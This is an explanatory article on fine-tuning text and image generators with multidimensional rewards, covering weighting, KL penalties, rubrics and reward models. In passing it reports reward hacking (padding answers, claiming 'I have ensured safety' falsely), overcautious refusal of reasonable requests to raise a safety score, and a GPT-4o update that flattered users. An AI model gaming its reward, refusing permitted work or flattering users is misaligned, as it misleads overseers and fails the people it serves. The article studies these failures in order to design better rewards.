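# Fine-tuning language and image generators with a multidimensional reward

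## How a prompt becomes a scored response and a training signal

Fine-tuning with a multidimensional reward adjusts a language model or an image generator after its initial training. The model being adjusted, called the generator, receives a prompt and produces a response, either text or an image. One or more reward models, which developers have trained or instructed to score responses, then grade the response on several qualities, such as correctness, safety, faithfulness to the prompt or visual appeal. Each separately scored quality is a dimension, and the list of a response's scores is its reward vector. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers use the method on chat assistants, reasoning models and text-to-image systems. In each case, somebody has to decide how much each score counts, because the qualities often conflict.

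The method grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which began with a single learned score. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, names a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues as the main starting point. In that work, people compared short clips of Atari play and a model learned to predict their choices. At OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the idea to language models, with one score for each response. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, did the same. Their labellers also rated summaries for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, but those ratings only helped evaluate the model and did not affect its reward. Systems with several scores followed the release of ChatGPT. These include Fine-Grained RLHF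 (2023), which used a separate reward model for each of several aspects of a text, and Safe RLHF (2024), which scored helpfulness and safety with separate models, both listed in *SAW* (2026). According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), the 2025 model Kimi k1.5 combined automatic answer checks, a learned reward model and a reward for length. In January 2026, *GDPO* questioned whether the standard training algorithm suits several rewards, and in November *WeLM-Image* described an image generator with four separately trained reward models.

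### One training step

At each step, the training program draws a new batch of prompts from a dataset. The generator produces several responses to each prompt, and the reward models score every response. A formula combines each response's scores, called its reward vector, into a single number. The program then changes the generator's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make higher-scoring responses more probable and lower-scoring ones less so. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training of ChatGPT's models similarly.

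In the standard setup for language models, as Lambert explains, a response does not affect the next prompt, and a single reward covers the whole response. This is simpler than most reinforcement learning, such as training a robot, where each action changes the situation the robot faces next.

A training run can involve millions of responses. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, gives 32 questions per step with 16 responses to each, so each update uses 512 responses. R1-Zero, one version of the model, was trained for 10,400 steps, which required more than five million responses. Image training can use the same batch size. *Unified Multimodal Autoregressive Modeling with Shared Context-Visual Tokenizer is Key to Unification* (2026) reports 32 prompts per step and 16 images for each, with 500 steps at a resolution of 512 by 512 pixels and another 100 at 960 by 960,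 for a total of roughly 300,000 images.

### Sampling a text and sampling an image

A language model usually writes its response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities. The program adds that token to the text, and the model predicts the next one from the longer text. The response ends when the model produces a special end token. Because the picks are random, 16 runs on one prompt normally give 16 different texts. Training depends on this variety because comparing identical responses provides no training signal. A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks less likely tokens. DeepSeek sampled at a temperature of 1 in the first stage of training R1 and lowered it to 0.7 in the second, where higher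 values led to incoherent text.

A diffusion model, the most common kind of image generator, starts with random noise. At each step, it uses the prompt to help estimate the noise in the image and removes some of it, until a clean picture remains. Different starting noise leads to different pictures. The survey *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains how training fits this process into the same framework. Each denoising step counts as an action, much like each token in a text, and the model receives a reward only after the last step.

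Flow-matching models, close relatives of diffusion models, normally follow a fixed path from a given noise pattern to an image. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) adds randomness along that path during training, which plays a role similar to temperature. More noise made the images more varied and helped training, but too much degraded them so badly that they received a reward of zero and training failed. Diffusion can also generate text. Ma and colleagues also cover language models that start from a fully masked text and fill in tokens in parallel.

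For both text and images, the reward usually applies to the finished output. For example, a summary with one false sentence receives a single score, and the simpler training algorithms then apply that score equally to every token.

### Four responses to one prompt

A generator might produce four responses to the prompt "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue, in under 100 words". Response A is accurate but reads like a textbook. Response B is easy to follow but somewhat imprecise about the physics. Response C is accurate and clear but well over 100 words. Response D is as easy to follow as B but gets most of the explanation wrong.

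The dimensions here are correctness, clarity and length compliance. A judge model, a general language model instructed to grade, could score correctness and clarity from 0 to 1. A word count determines the score for length compliance, which is 1 for a response within the limit and 0 for a longer one. *SPARD* (2026) describes the general form, in which the judge model receives the response with one criterion at a time and returns a score for each. These scores make up the reward vector. An image's reward vector has the same form but different entries. In *WeLM-Image*, they are the match between image and prompt, aesthetics, the rendering of text in the image, and visual naturalness.

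The update needs one number per response, and the formula that produces it is the combination rule. The most common rule is a weighted sum. It multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results:

total = (weight for correctness × correctness) + (weight for clarity × clarity) + (weight for length × length compliance)

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) calls the weighted sum the dominant practical workaround for the fact that a single generator generally can't reach the maximum on every dimension at once. The table applies three sets of weights to the same four reward vectors, with the highest total in bold.

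| Response | Correctness | Clarity | Length compliance | Total, equal weights (1, 1, 1) | Total, correctness doubled (2, 1, 1) | Total, length ignored (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1 | 2.3 | **3.2** | 1.3 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | **2.5** | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.7 | 2.6 | **1.7** |
| D | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Group average | | | | 2.175 | 2.85 | 1.425 |

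B wins with equal weights, A wins when correctness counts double, and C wins when length does not count. Smaller changes to the weights are also enough to change the winner. A overtakes B once correctness weighs more than about 1.67 times as much as clarity, and C comes first when correctness and clarity each have a weight of 1 and length has a weight below 0.2.

B matches D on clarity and length and is more correct, so D can't score higher than B under any non-negative weights. One response dominates another when it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one, so B dominates D. None of A, B and C dominates another. A is more correct than B but less clear, C is clearer than A but too long, and B keeps to the length limit that C breaks but is less correct than C. These three form the Pareto front, the set of options that no other available option dominates.

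We can reject D in favour of B without deciding which dimensions matter more, but choosing among A, B and C requires that decision, which the weights express. Researchers also apply these terms to whole generators, comparing them by their average score on each dimension. *SAW* describes a family of training methods that search directly for generators on the Pareto front.

### From totals to an update

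The update compares each response's total with an expected level and uses the difference, called the advantage. A positive advantage raises the probability of the tokens or denoising steps that led to the response, a negative advantage lowers it, and a larger advantage in either direction changes it more. Early RLHF systems mostly used PPO, an algorithm that trains an extra network to predict the expected reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind the DeepSeek figures above, replaces that network's prediction with the average total for responses to the same prompt, then divides each difference by the spread of the totals.

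With equal weights, the advantages before any rescaling are +0.325 for B, +0.125 for A, +0.025 for D and −0.475 for C, so the strongest training signal is to stay under 100 words. D is slightly reinforced even though B dominates it, because C's low total lowers the average. Doubling the weight on correctness changes the advantages to +0.35 for A, +0.25 for B, −0.25 for C and −0.35 for D. Ignoring length instead gives +0.275 for C, +0.075 for B, −0.125 for A and −0.225 for D.

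The weights therefore determine whether training encourages or discourages three of the four responses. A single update changes the generator very little. Over thousands of prompts, however, weights that favour C tend to produce a generator that explains things well but exceeds its limits, and weights that favour A tend to produce one that is correct but hard for a child to follow.

Developers of real systems face the same choice. R1 tended to mix languages in its written reasoning, so DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. This slightly lowered the model's performance in DeepSeek's tests, but the company kept the reward because people found the result more readable. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, with an additional reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users and endorsed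 their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding such behaviour in check. The company wrote that "the set of reward signals, and their relative weighting, shapes the behavior", which also applies to the blue-sky example.

### The penalty for drifting from the original model

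Most training setups also include a penalty that grows as the generator moves away from the model it started as. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to all responses and increases as their probabilities diverge. Ziegler and colleagues built it into the reward by dividing the current generator's probability of writing a response by the original model's, then subtracting a multiple of the logarithm of that ratio. If the current generator has become 20 times as likely as the original to write response B, the natural logarithm of the ratio is about 3. With a multiplier of 0.1, B loses 0.3 and drops from 2.5 to 2.2, which puts it below A if the current generator is as likely to write A as the original was.

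Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the generator from producing only one kind of response, and it keeps the responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. Scores are less trustworthy on unfamiliar responses, and a generator may learn to score well without improving, a problem known as reward hacking. The penalty also limits the reward. When Ziegler and colleagues let a model move further from the original, it received a higher reward but wrote less natural text.

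Their work also gives a reason for the penalty that relates more directly to the choice of dimensions. In one task, labellers judged only the style of a continuation, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, qualities that had no score of their own.

Experiments on images gave similar results. *Flow-GRPO* trained one generator to place the right objects in a scene and another to render text correctly. Without the penalty, image quality and scores from models of human preference fell significantly for both generators. *Flow-GRPO* also trained a third generator directly on a model of human preference. Without the penalty, its measured image quality held up, probably because the quality measures overlapped with the reward, but its images lost their variety.

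Opinion has shifted on whether language models need the penalty. According to Lambert, it remains part of most RLHF as of 2026, but many developers switch it off when they train models to reason. Most of the papers surveyed in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) keep it, while three well-known variants of the training algorithm, DAPO, Dr. GRPO and Lite PPO, drop it. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several studies from 2025 in which models did better without it. One likely explanation is that reasoning tasks often have answers that a program can check, and the check stays reliable however unusual the surrounding text becomes. That argument is weaker for images, because a picture can pass a program's check for three apples or a legible sign and still look bad.

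Some developers who keep the penalty update the reference model during training. If the reference stays fixed, the accumulated penalty can outweigh the reward and stall learning. Wang and colleagues describe ProRL, a method that periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the generator to prevent this. DeepSeek did the same every 400 steps when training R1-Zero, with a penalty multiplier of only 0.001.

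## Choosing which qualities to score

In the blue-sky example, the update used only each response's total score, so the judge model could have given one overall grade instead of separate scores for correctness, clarity and length. Separate scores require more judging, and somebody has to decide which qualities to score.

### What separate scores are good for

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2023) defend reward vectors in *Scalar Reward is Not Enough*, a reply to a 2021 paper in which Silver and colleagues proposed that maximising a single reward is enough to produce intelligence. A single number, or scalar, is a vector with one entry, so any method that handles vectors also handles scalars. The reverse isn't true, because turning a vector into one number discards information. Response B's total of 2.5 came from scores of 0.6, 0.9 and 1, but scores of 1, 0.5 and 1 would give the same total.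 Vamplew and colleagues add that a scalar fixes one weighting of the goals in advance, and that training on a weighted sum can't reach some possible trade-offs.

With a single score, a person inspecting the system also can't tell whether it rates a plan highly because the plan is useful or because it will please someone. Separate scores for each goal let the person see the reason and change how much each goal counts.

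Both arguments face the same objection. If a formula turns the vector into one number and training uses only that number, the system has an ordinary single objective, which is the formula's output. The update is the same whether the reward model adds up correctness, clarity and length internally or the training program adds them afterwards. Pointing out the limits of weighted sums doesn't answer this objection, because a developer can use another formula that still returns one number.

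The objection is right about the update, but developers also use the scores for other purposes, such as diagnosis. With equal weights, the accurate response A and the mostly wrong response D had nearly equal totals, 2.3 and 2.2. A developer who logs only totals can't tell whether a generator is drifting towards responses like A or like D.

Separate scores also give some control over the trade-off. A developer who has stored the scores can apply new weights to old responses without paying anyone to judge them again. Vamplew and colleagues propose a cycle in which a system learns a range of behaviours for different goals, an overseer reviews the results of the chosen behaviour, and the goals change in response. Changing the weights takes effect more slowly in a fine-tuned generator than in an agent that uses its value estimates to choose each action. New weights would alter the agent's next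 choice, but the generator doesn't use the reward when it produces a response, so it stays the same until someone trains it further.

Finally, each quality can have its own data. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that picks up objects. Anyone can see whether the robot grasped the object, but judging the stability of the grasp or the long-term wear takes an expert, and a reward model trained on everyone's judgements at once can dilute the expert's. The researchers trained a separate reward model on each judge's preferences, and this beat the existing methods they tested in simulated landing, running and drawer-closing tasks. Those tasks didn't involve generating text or images, but the same approach is easy to apply there. For a medical answer, doctors can judge whether it is accurate, patients can judge whether it is clear, and a program can count the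 words.

### What developers score in text and in images

For text, the usual candidates are correctness, helpfulness, safety, style, length and format, and the choice depends on the product. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) reports that the criteria for chat and role-playing data in the language model GLM-5 include instruction following, expressiveness, creativity, coherence and consistency over long dialogues. For medical questions, *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggests criteria such as factual correctness, completeness, harmlessness and empathy.

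Safety usually needs its own score because it can conflict with helpfulness. Shan and Shao describe how a generator can raise its safety score by refusing reasonable requests. A separate helpfulness score shows when this makes the generator less helpful.

Designers often enforce length and format as rules instead of scoring them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images, and gave zero reward to any response that exceeded the length limit, repeated itself endlessly or mixed languages, however good its content. DeepSeek instead gave R1 a graded score for keeping to one language, so a strong answer could make up for a few foreign words.

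Most image prompts have no single correct output, so faithfulness to the prompt is scored instead of correctness. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) scores faithfulness without regard to beauty. Its reward model first checks for the right objects in the right number, then attributes such as colour and material, then positions, and finally actions and poses. An image with the wrong objects gets a low score regardless of the rest. A second score covers composition, lighting and texture. A third covers portraits, including facial attractiveness, realistic skin and hair, and errors such as the wrong number of fingers.

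Other developers divide quality differently. *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* (2026) uses one score for anatomy, text rendering and intact objects, and another for matching the requested style. It also uses a face-recognition model to check that a character's identity stays the same. In *Unified Multimodal Autoregressive Modeling with Shared Context-Visual Tokenizer is Key to Unification*, a program reads the text in the image and counts how many edits would turn it into the requested text, an object detector checks the contents, and two general models of human preference score the image's appearance. A deformed hand lowers a portrait score in one system and a general quality score in another, so scores with similar names aren't comparable across systems. *VisionReward* (2024) divides image quality more finely, into yes/no questions.

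Unwanted content can mean a defect, such as a sixth finger, or material that the developer doesn't want the generator to produce at all. The scores above deal mainly with defects. *WeLM-Image* removed pornography before training, along with blurry and duplicate pictures, when it filtered about 5 billion images down to 0.6 billion. Neither *WeLM-Image* nor Xu and colleagues list safety among their rewards. Filtering limits what a generator learns but doesn't penalize it for producing an explicit image anyway.

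### Fixed dimensions or a rubric for each prompt

Every dimension so far applies one description to many prompts, whereas a rubric is a list of criteria that a person or a model writes for one prompt. One medical question in Gunjal and colleagues' data is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. Under its rubric, the response should recommend about 150 milliequivalents, apply the right formula and explain why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first. These criteria are more specific than a fixed criterion such as "contains correct information", so a judge model can check them without knowing much medicine.

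Gunjal and colleagues compared the two approaches by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, with GRPO on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. Larger models used reference answers to write a rubric for each question, with an average of 7.5 criteria. The fixed alternative had four criteria: correctness, completeness, conciseness and helpfulness. It did worse than the prompt-specific rubrics, which the researchers attribute to general criteria missing requirements and common mistakes. The fixed criteria also had equal weights, but this probably doesn't explain the gap, since removing the different weights from the prompt-specific rubrics did no harm in another of their experiments.

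Another experiment separated the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The table shows results on 1,000 held-out prompts from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall grade from a judge model | 23.9% |
| Overall grade, with a reference answer for comparison | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
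| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone improved the result almost as much as a rubric alone, and using both worked best. HealthBench also grades responses with prompt-specific rubrics, which favours generators trained on such rubrics. However, the rubric-trained model also did up to 7% better in relative terms than one trained on overall grades on multiple-choice science questions, which were graded without a rubric.

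Rubrics can also make a judge less accurate. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to pick the better response in each of 350 difficult pairs. It was right 55.6% of the time without a rubric, but only 42.9% of the time with rubrics that a model had written from the prompt alone. This is likely because automatically written rubrics tend to favour surface qualities such as clarity and coherence over the knowledge that a task requires (*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

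Shen and colleagues improved the rubrics by showing the rubric writer eight sample responses. If more than two of the eight satisfied a criterion, the writer split it into narrower ones. The program discarded criteria that favoured a weak model's responses over a strong model's and criteria that repeated others, and it stopped after 15 rejections. The average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20. With weights that reduced the influence of overlapping criteria, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 73.3%. Most of the recovery came from the sample responses, which raised accuracy to 66.8% before any refinement. A second judge, Llama 3.1-405B, also needed the refinement to beat the 57.4% it reached without a rubric. The sample responses alone brought it back to 56.0%, and the full method raised it to 64.8%.

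The same idea works for images. The method in *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) writes five candidate rubrics for each pair of responses that people have compared. A separate check then applies each rubric to the pair, and the method revises or discards any that don't favor the response people preferred.

Separate scores let a developer track average correctness over a whole training run, but prompt-specific rubrics make this harder because a criterion about 150 milliequivalents, for example, applies to only one question. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) label each criterion with a category such as factual accuracy, reasoning or safety. The labels don't affect the reward, but a developer could use them to report results by dimension. RLCF, a method Shan and Shao describe, combines the two approaches by adding universal criteria and automatic checks to each prompt's checklist.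 Rubrics for every prompt take more work to write and apply, so fixed dimensions remain attractive where the same few qualities matter for every prompt, as they do for many images.

### Five tests for a proposed dimension

**Can judges agree on it?** If careful judges disagree about a quality, its score is partly noise. Shan and Shao cite results in which scores for broad qualities such as helpfulness matched the human consensus only moderately, with a Kendall's tau of 0.3 to 0.4 (1 means two rankings are identical, and around 0 means they are unrelated). Narrower wording helps, and Tkachenko and colleagues require each criterion to test one thing and state exactly what counts as a pass. Agreement among models isn't enough, though. *RUBAS* (2026), a study of safety training for AI agents, compared rubrics from three models with a human-revised version. All four led to broadly similar scores,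 but the human-revised version was generally stricter, so the models' rubrics may all have been too lenient.

**Does it vary among the generator's responses?** A score that is the same for every response to a prompt has no effect on which ones GRPO favours. Near-ties cause a similar problem. Yu and colleagues note that when a program scores a transcription by its similarity to the original, responses with one mistake and with ten can both score above 0.9, so they stretch such scores apart within each group before combining them. A dimension that never varies may still be worth monitoring, since a generator that is always safe now could become less safe as training rewards other qualities.

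**Does it add information to the existing scores?** Suppose a developer adds "readability" to the blue-sky example and the judge scores each response's readability the same as its clarity. With equal weights, the totals become 2.7 for A, 3.4 for B, 2.5 for C and 3.1 for D. D, which gets most of the explanation wrong, now beats the accurate response A because clarity counts twice. A developer can check for this by removing a dimension, training again and seeing what changes, as *RUBAS* did with each of its dimensions.

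Some qualities apply only to certain prompts. A portrait score, for example, is meaningless for a mountain landscape. Gunjal and colleagues used four fixed criteria, including one for "actionable information", which suits a patient's question about a rash better than a question about whether boric acid dissolves in ethanol. If the judge has to give a score anyway, it may reward irrelevant additions, such as practical tips in a chemistry answer. A developer can avoid this by switching the dimension off for prompts where it doesn't apply.

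**How could a generator raise the score without improving the quality?** In Shan and Shao's examples, it pads a response to look complete or writes "I have ensured safety" without doing so. Tkachenko and colleagues look for such loopholes before training. They have one model write deliberately bad responses that might still score well on the rubric, have a second model list the defects, and add those defects as new criteria. They also delete criteria that an evasive response could satisfy.

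### Length and aesthetics

Length can be scored with perfect agreement, because two programs that count words the same way always get the same result. It also varies among responses, but a yes/no score for staying under a limit stops varying once every response complies.

Length does badly on the other tests. No single length suits both a recipe and a legal analysis, and a limit of 100 words only applies to prompts that set one. The score is also very easy to raise. The one-word response "Scattering" to the blue-sky prompt gets full marks for length, and if the score favours longer responses, a generator can add filler.

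Length may not need its own score, even when responses are too long. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a training run on prompts with detailed instructions and an average of about seven expert criteria each. The average score on 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, while responses shrank from 1,097 to 733 tokens. The test was small, the researchers used the same prompts to choose the best version of the model, and some of the criteria may have concerned length. Even so, scores improved without longer responses. For most purposes, a rule that enforces any limit set in the prompt, plus a general maximum to control costs, works better than a length score.

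Aesthetics has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. People often disagree about it because tastes differ, and any aesthetic score reflects the taste of whoever defined it. *WeLM-Image* says that the model used to rate its training images captures the developers' "internal criteria" for visual appeal. Xu and colleagues narrowed the question by having people give each image two ratings from 1 to 5, one for clarity, lighting, colour, style and texture, and the other for structural and physical correctness.

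Aesthetic quality still varies among images from strong generators when other qualities no longer do. Xu and colleagues observe that these generators usually follow the prompt and avoid distortions, so a comparison between two of their images depends on texture and appeal. An aesthetic score also adds information, because an image can follow the prompt and still be ugly. But it doesn't replace a check for defects. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that common image rewards, including aesthetic ones, fail to penalise malformed structures.

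Aesthetics applies to nearly every image prompt, but the standard changes with the type of image. Good lighting matters in a photograph but hardly at all in a flow chart. The system in *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* therefore uses different standards for design work and photorealistic images. A beautiful image can score well on aesthetics even if it doesn't show what the prompt asked for, so Xu and colleagues treat faithfulness as the more basic requirement. Aesthetics is worth scoring if the developer defines it for each type of image and also scores faithfulness.

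### Too few dimensions and too many

If a quality has no score, training can degrade it to improve the scored ones, as happened to image quality in the *Flow-GRPO* experiments without the KL penalty. A short list can also leave out useful detail. When Gunjal and colleagues kept only the criteria labelled essential, their model scored 34.9% on HealthBench, versus 37.2% with the full rubrics.

Adding dimensions makes the choice of weights matter more. If the scores are independent and never tie, the chance that one of two random responses scores higher than the other on every dimension is 2 × (1/2)^d, where d is the number of dimensions. That is 25% with three dimensions and about 0.2% with ten, so with ten, almost every comparison depends on the weights. Serious failures also affect the total score less. With 25 equally weighted criteria, a response that recommends a dangerous drug dose loses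 only 4% of the maximum score for it.

More criteria also require more judging. For an update with 512 responses, as in DeepSeek's training, 27 criteria per response require 13,824 verdicts. A judge model can return all the verdicts for a response at once, which reduces the number of calls but makes each one more complicated.

More criteria can still improve a rubric if the additions are good. Tkachenko and colleagues measured how closely the rankings from their rubrics matched those from expert rubrics, where 1 is a perfect match. Their initial rubrics averaged 20.6 criteria and scored 0.364. The first two rounds of additions brought the average to 24.6 criteria and lowered the score slightly, to 0.362. Two further rounds, based on flaws and omissions in test responses, brought the average to 31.0 and raised the score to 0.395. Removing misleading criteria then left an average of 26.7 and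 raised the score to 0.408.

A developer can also group many small criteria into a few dimensions. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a method that reduces rubrics of 20 to 30 items to two to five dimensions in order to limit reward hacking. A judge passes or fails each dimension. Having fewer dimensions leaves fewer weights to set, but five pass/fail verdicts allow only 32 reward vectors, so more responses will tie and training will have fewer differences to learn from.

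## Models that score each quality

After choosing the dimensions, a developer needs scorers that can grade millions of responses on each. Scorers come in four main kinds, and one training run often uses several.

| Scorer | Input | Output | Training objective | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference model | Prompt and response | One number with no fixed scale | Score the response people preferred above the other one | Rewards features that merely tend to accompany good responses |
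| Multi-output model | Prompt and response | One number per dimension | Match people's ratings on each dimension | Lets one quality affect another's score |
| Judge model | Prompt, response, and questions or a rubric | Answers, a rating or the probability of "yes" | Often none, sometimes matching human answers or choices | Applies criteria too leniently or misreads the response |
| Program | Response and the requirement to check | Pass or fail, or a share | None | Misses whatever its rule leaves out |

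### Preference models trained on pairs

A preference model learns from preference pairs, in which a person has marked one of two responses as better. It is usually a pretrained model with a small network on top that outputs a single number, r. During training, the model scores both responses, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference into the probability that a person would prefer response A to response B:

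P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The loss, which training is meant to reduce, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. *DiT-Reward* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses this standard loss for images, and it works the same way for text.

Suppose a clarity model gives 1.5 to response B from the blue-sky example and 0.5 to response A. The difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% probability that a person finds B clearer. The loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose B and 1.31 if the labeller chose A. The correction to the scores is proportional to the predicted probability of the response the labeller did not choose, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second.

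Only the difference between the scores affects the loss. Adding 10 to both would not change the loss, so a score of 1.5 means little on its own.

To score several dimensions this way, a developer collects separate choices for each. In *OneReward*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025) had people pick the best and worst of several candidates on each criterion for an image-editing system. If the candidates in a set hardly differed on a criterion, the researchers discarded that criterion for that set.

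The usual test of a preference model is how often it gives the higher score to the response that people preferred. Yang and colleagues report results on HPDv3, a benchmark that includes images from relatively recent generators. ImageReward, an early model, matched the human preference on 58.6% of pairs, HPSv3 on 76.9% and their own DiT-Reward on 77.6%. Even the best of these differed from the human label on more than a fifth of pairs, although people also disagree with one another.

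Reward models trained on the same data can still make different mistakes. DiT-Reward and HPSv3 shared a mixture of training data, but DiT-Reward started as an image generator and HPSv3 as a vision-language model. When Yang and colleagues trained a generator with each reward model for long enough, HPSv3 led to excessive saturation and contrast, while DiT-Reward led to muted colours, stray faces and weaker faithfulness to the prompt.

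### Image scorers that penalise detail

Many image preference models build on CLIP or BLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that this origin makes them undervalue richly detailed images. CLIP compares an image with a text by measuring the similarity of their internal representations, which the researchers approximate as:

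similarity ≈ shared information / √(information in the prompt × information in the image)

Suppose a prompt contains 4 units of information. A plain image contains 4 units and shares 3 with the prompt, so its similarity is 3/√16 = 0.75. A more detailed image contains 10 units and shares 3.5, so its similarity is 3.5/√40, or about 0.55. The second image shows more of the prompt's content but scores lower because most of its detail isn't in the prompt.

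To test this, the researchers had a language model expand 360,000 user prompts and gave the expanded prompts to newer image generators. They ranked each new image above two older images made for the original prompt, one of which a person had preferred to the other. The table shows how often several scorers agreed with these rankings.

| Scorer | Older image that a person preferred above the one rejected | New detailed image above the older preferred one |
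|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.3% | 52.8% |
| ImageReward | 64.6% | 58.0% |
| HPS v2 | 67.0% | 71.6% |
| PickScore | 74.8% | 75.4% |
| Ba and colleagues' combined scorer | 66.4% | 100% |

CLIP and ImageReward barely favoured the detailed images, but PickScore, which also builds on CLIP, favoured them three times out of four, so the problem varies a lot between scorers. The 100% is also less impressive than it looks, because nobody compared the images in the last column. The researchers assumed the new ones were better, and a scorer could succeed by detecting the look of the newer generators. On the pairs that people did compare, the new scorer did worse than PickScore.

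A small user study gives better evidence that people like the extra detail. Ten people compared images for 300 prompts. They preferred a generator trained on the researchers' image-only scorer to the untrained generator 70.9% of the time, and to a generator trained on PickScore 61.7% of the time.

This error matters most when a developer uses such a scorer for faithfulness. An image that shows everything in the prompt against an elaborate background can lose points for the background, even if another dimension rewards that background. The penalty is sometimes right, as when the prompt asks for a simple drawing.

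### Models with one output per dimension

A multi-output reward model has a shared network and a separate output for each dimension. It learns from ratings. For Qwen-Image-2.0, for example, people gave each image two scores from 1 to 5. A common loss adds up the squared differences between the predicted and human ratings. If people rate an image 5 for visual quality and 3 for structure, and the model predicts 4.2 and 3.5, the loss is 0.8² + 0.5² = 0.89.

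This loss favours middling predictions when people disagree. If half of the raters give an image 1 and the other half give it 5, the prediction with the lowest loss is 3, a rating that nobody gave. People also use rating scales differently, so a strict rater's 3 may mean the same as a lenient rater's 4. Preference pairs avoid that problem because each person only has to say which response is better. But unlike preference pairs, ratings show whether both responses are good or both are bad.

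The shared network makes these models efficient, but it can also easily conflate dimensions. If clear summaries in the training data are usually accurate too, the network can lower its loss by using signs of clarity to predict accuracy. It will then overrate the accuracy of a clear summary with factual errors.

### Judge models that answer questions

A judge model receives the prompt, the response and a list of questions. The simplest score is the share of questions it answers with "yes", so four "yes" answers out of five give a score of 0.8.

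A program can instead score a response by the probability that the judge assigns to "yes" before answering. Two responses with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55 would normally both get a "yes" and tie at 1, but the probabilities separate them. The generator can then learn from smaller differences between responses, provided that the judge's probabilities reflect real differences in quality.

Gong and colleagues have a judge compare a new image with a reference image on one criterion, such as aesthetics or consistency with the surroundings, and use the probability that it answers "yes" as the reward. The question also has to include the editing task, because a well-drawn object that would successfully fill an empty area is a failure if the task is to remove something.

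Specific criteria, like those in the sodium bicarbonate rubric, reduce how much knowledge the judge needs. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) reduces this further by supplying the correct answer with each criterion. *V-Rubrics* (2026) adds "pitfall" criteria for common mistakes.

A general model can score each quality without special training, but such models are often poor at judging images. On a test of questions about visual quality, GPT-4o was right 62% to 73% of the time, depending on the dimension. A smaller model that *VisionReward* fine-tuned on human answers was right 79% to 84% of the time.

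### How VisionReward turns answers into a score

VisionReward divides image quality into five dimensions: faithfulness to the prompt, composition, technical quality, fidelity of details and bodies, and safety combined with emotion. These contain 18 narrower qualities and 61 yes/no questions.

Most of the narrower qualities have several questions of increasing strictness. For hands, the four questions are whether the hands avoid serious errors, avoid obvious errors, are essentially correct, and are perfect. Hands with minor errors get a yes on the first two and a no on the last two. A separate question, answered before these, is whether the image contains any hands.

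The researchers fine-tuned a vision-language model, CogVLM2, to answer these questions, using roughly equal numbers of positive and negative examples for each. For faithfulness, they used an existing scorer, VQAScore.

They then fitted the weights to people's overall preferences. An image's score is the sum of the weights of the questions answered "yes". For each of 44,000 pairs of images, the fitting program subtracted one image's answers from the other's and adjusted the weights to predict which image people had preferred. This is the Bradley–Terry method again, with a weighted sum of answers in place of a neural network's output.

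The first fit gave some questions negative weights, although a "yes" to any of them should count in an image's favour. This happened because the questions overlap; an image that is "very clear" is also "clear", for example. When two answers nearly always agree, the fit can give one too much weight and offset it with a negative weight on the other. The researchers set negative weights to zero and repeated the fit until the weights settled, which left 27 questions with a weight of zero. The table shows some of the results.

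| Question | Weight |
|---|---|
| Does the image show what the prompt describes? | 2.354 |
| Is the image not empty? | 0.583 |
| Is the image not monotonous? | 0.211 |
| Is the main subject prominent? | 0.131 |
| Are the human hands perfect? | 0.072 |
| Is the image symmetrical? | 0.069 |
| Does the image avoid serious harmfulness? | 0.015 |
| Are the image details realistic? | 0 |

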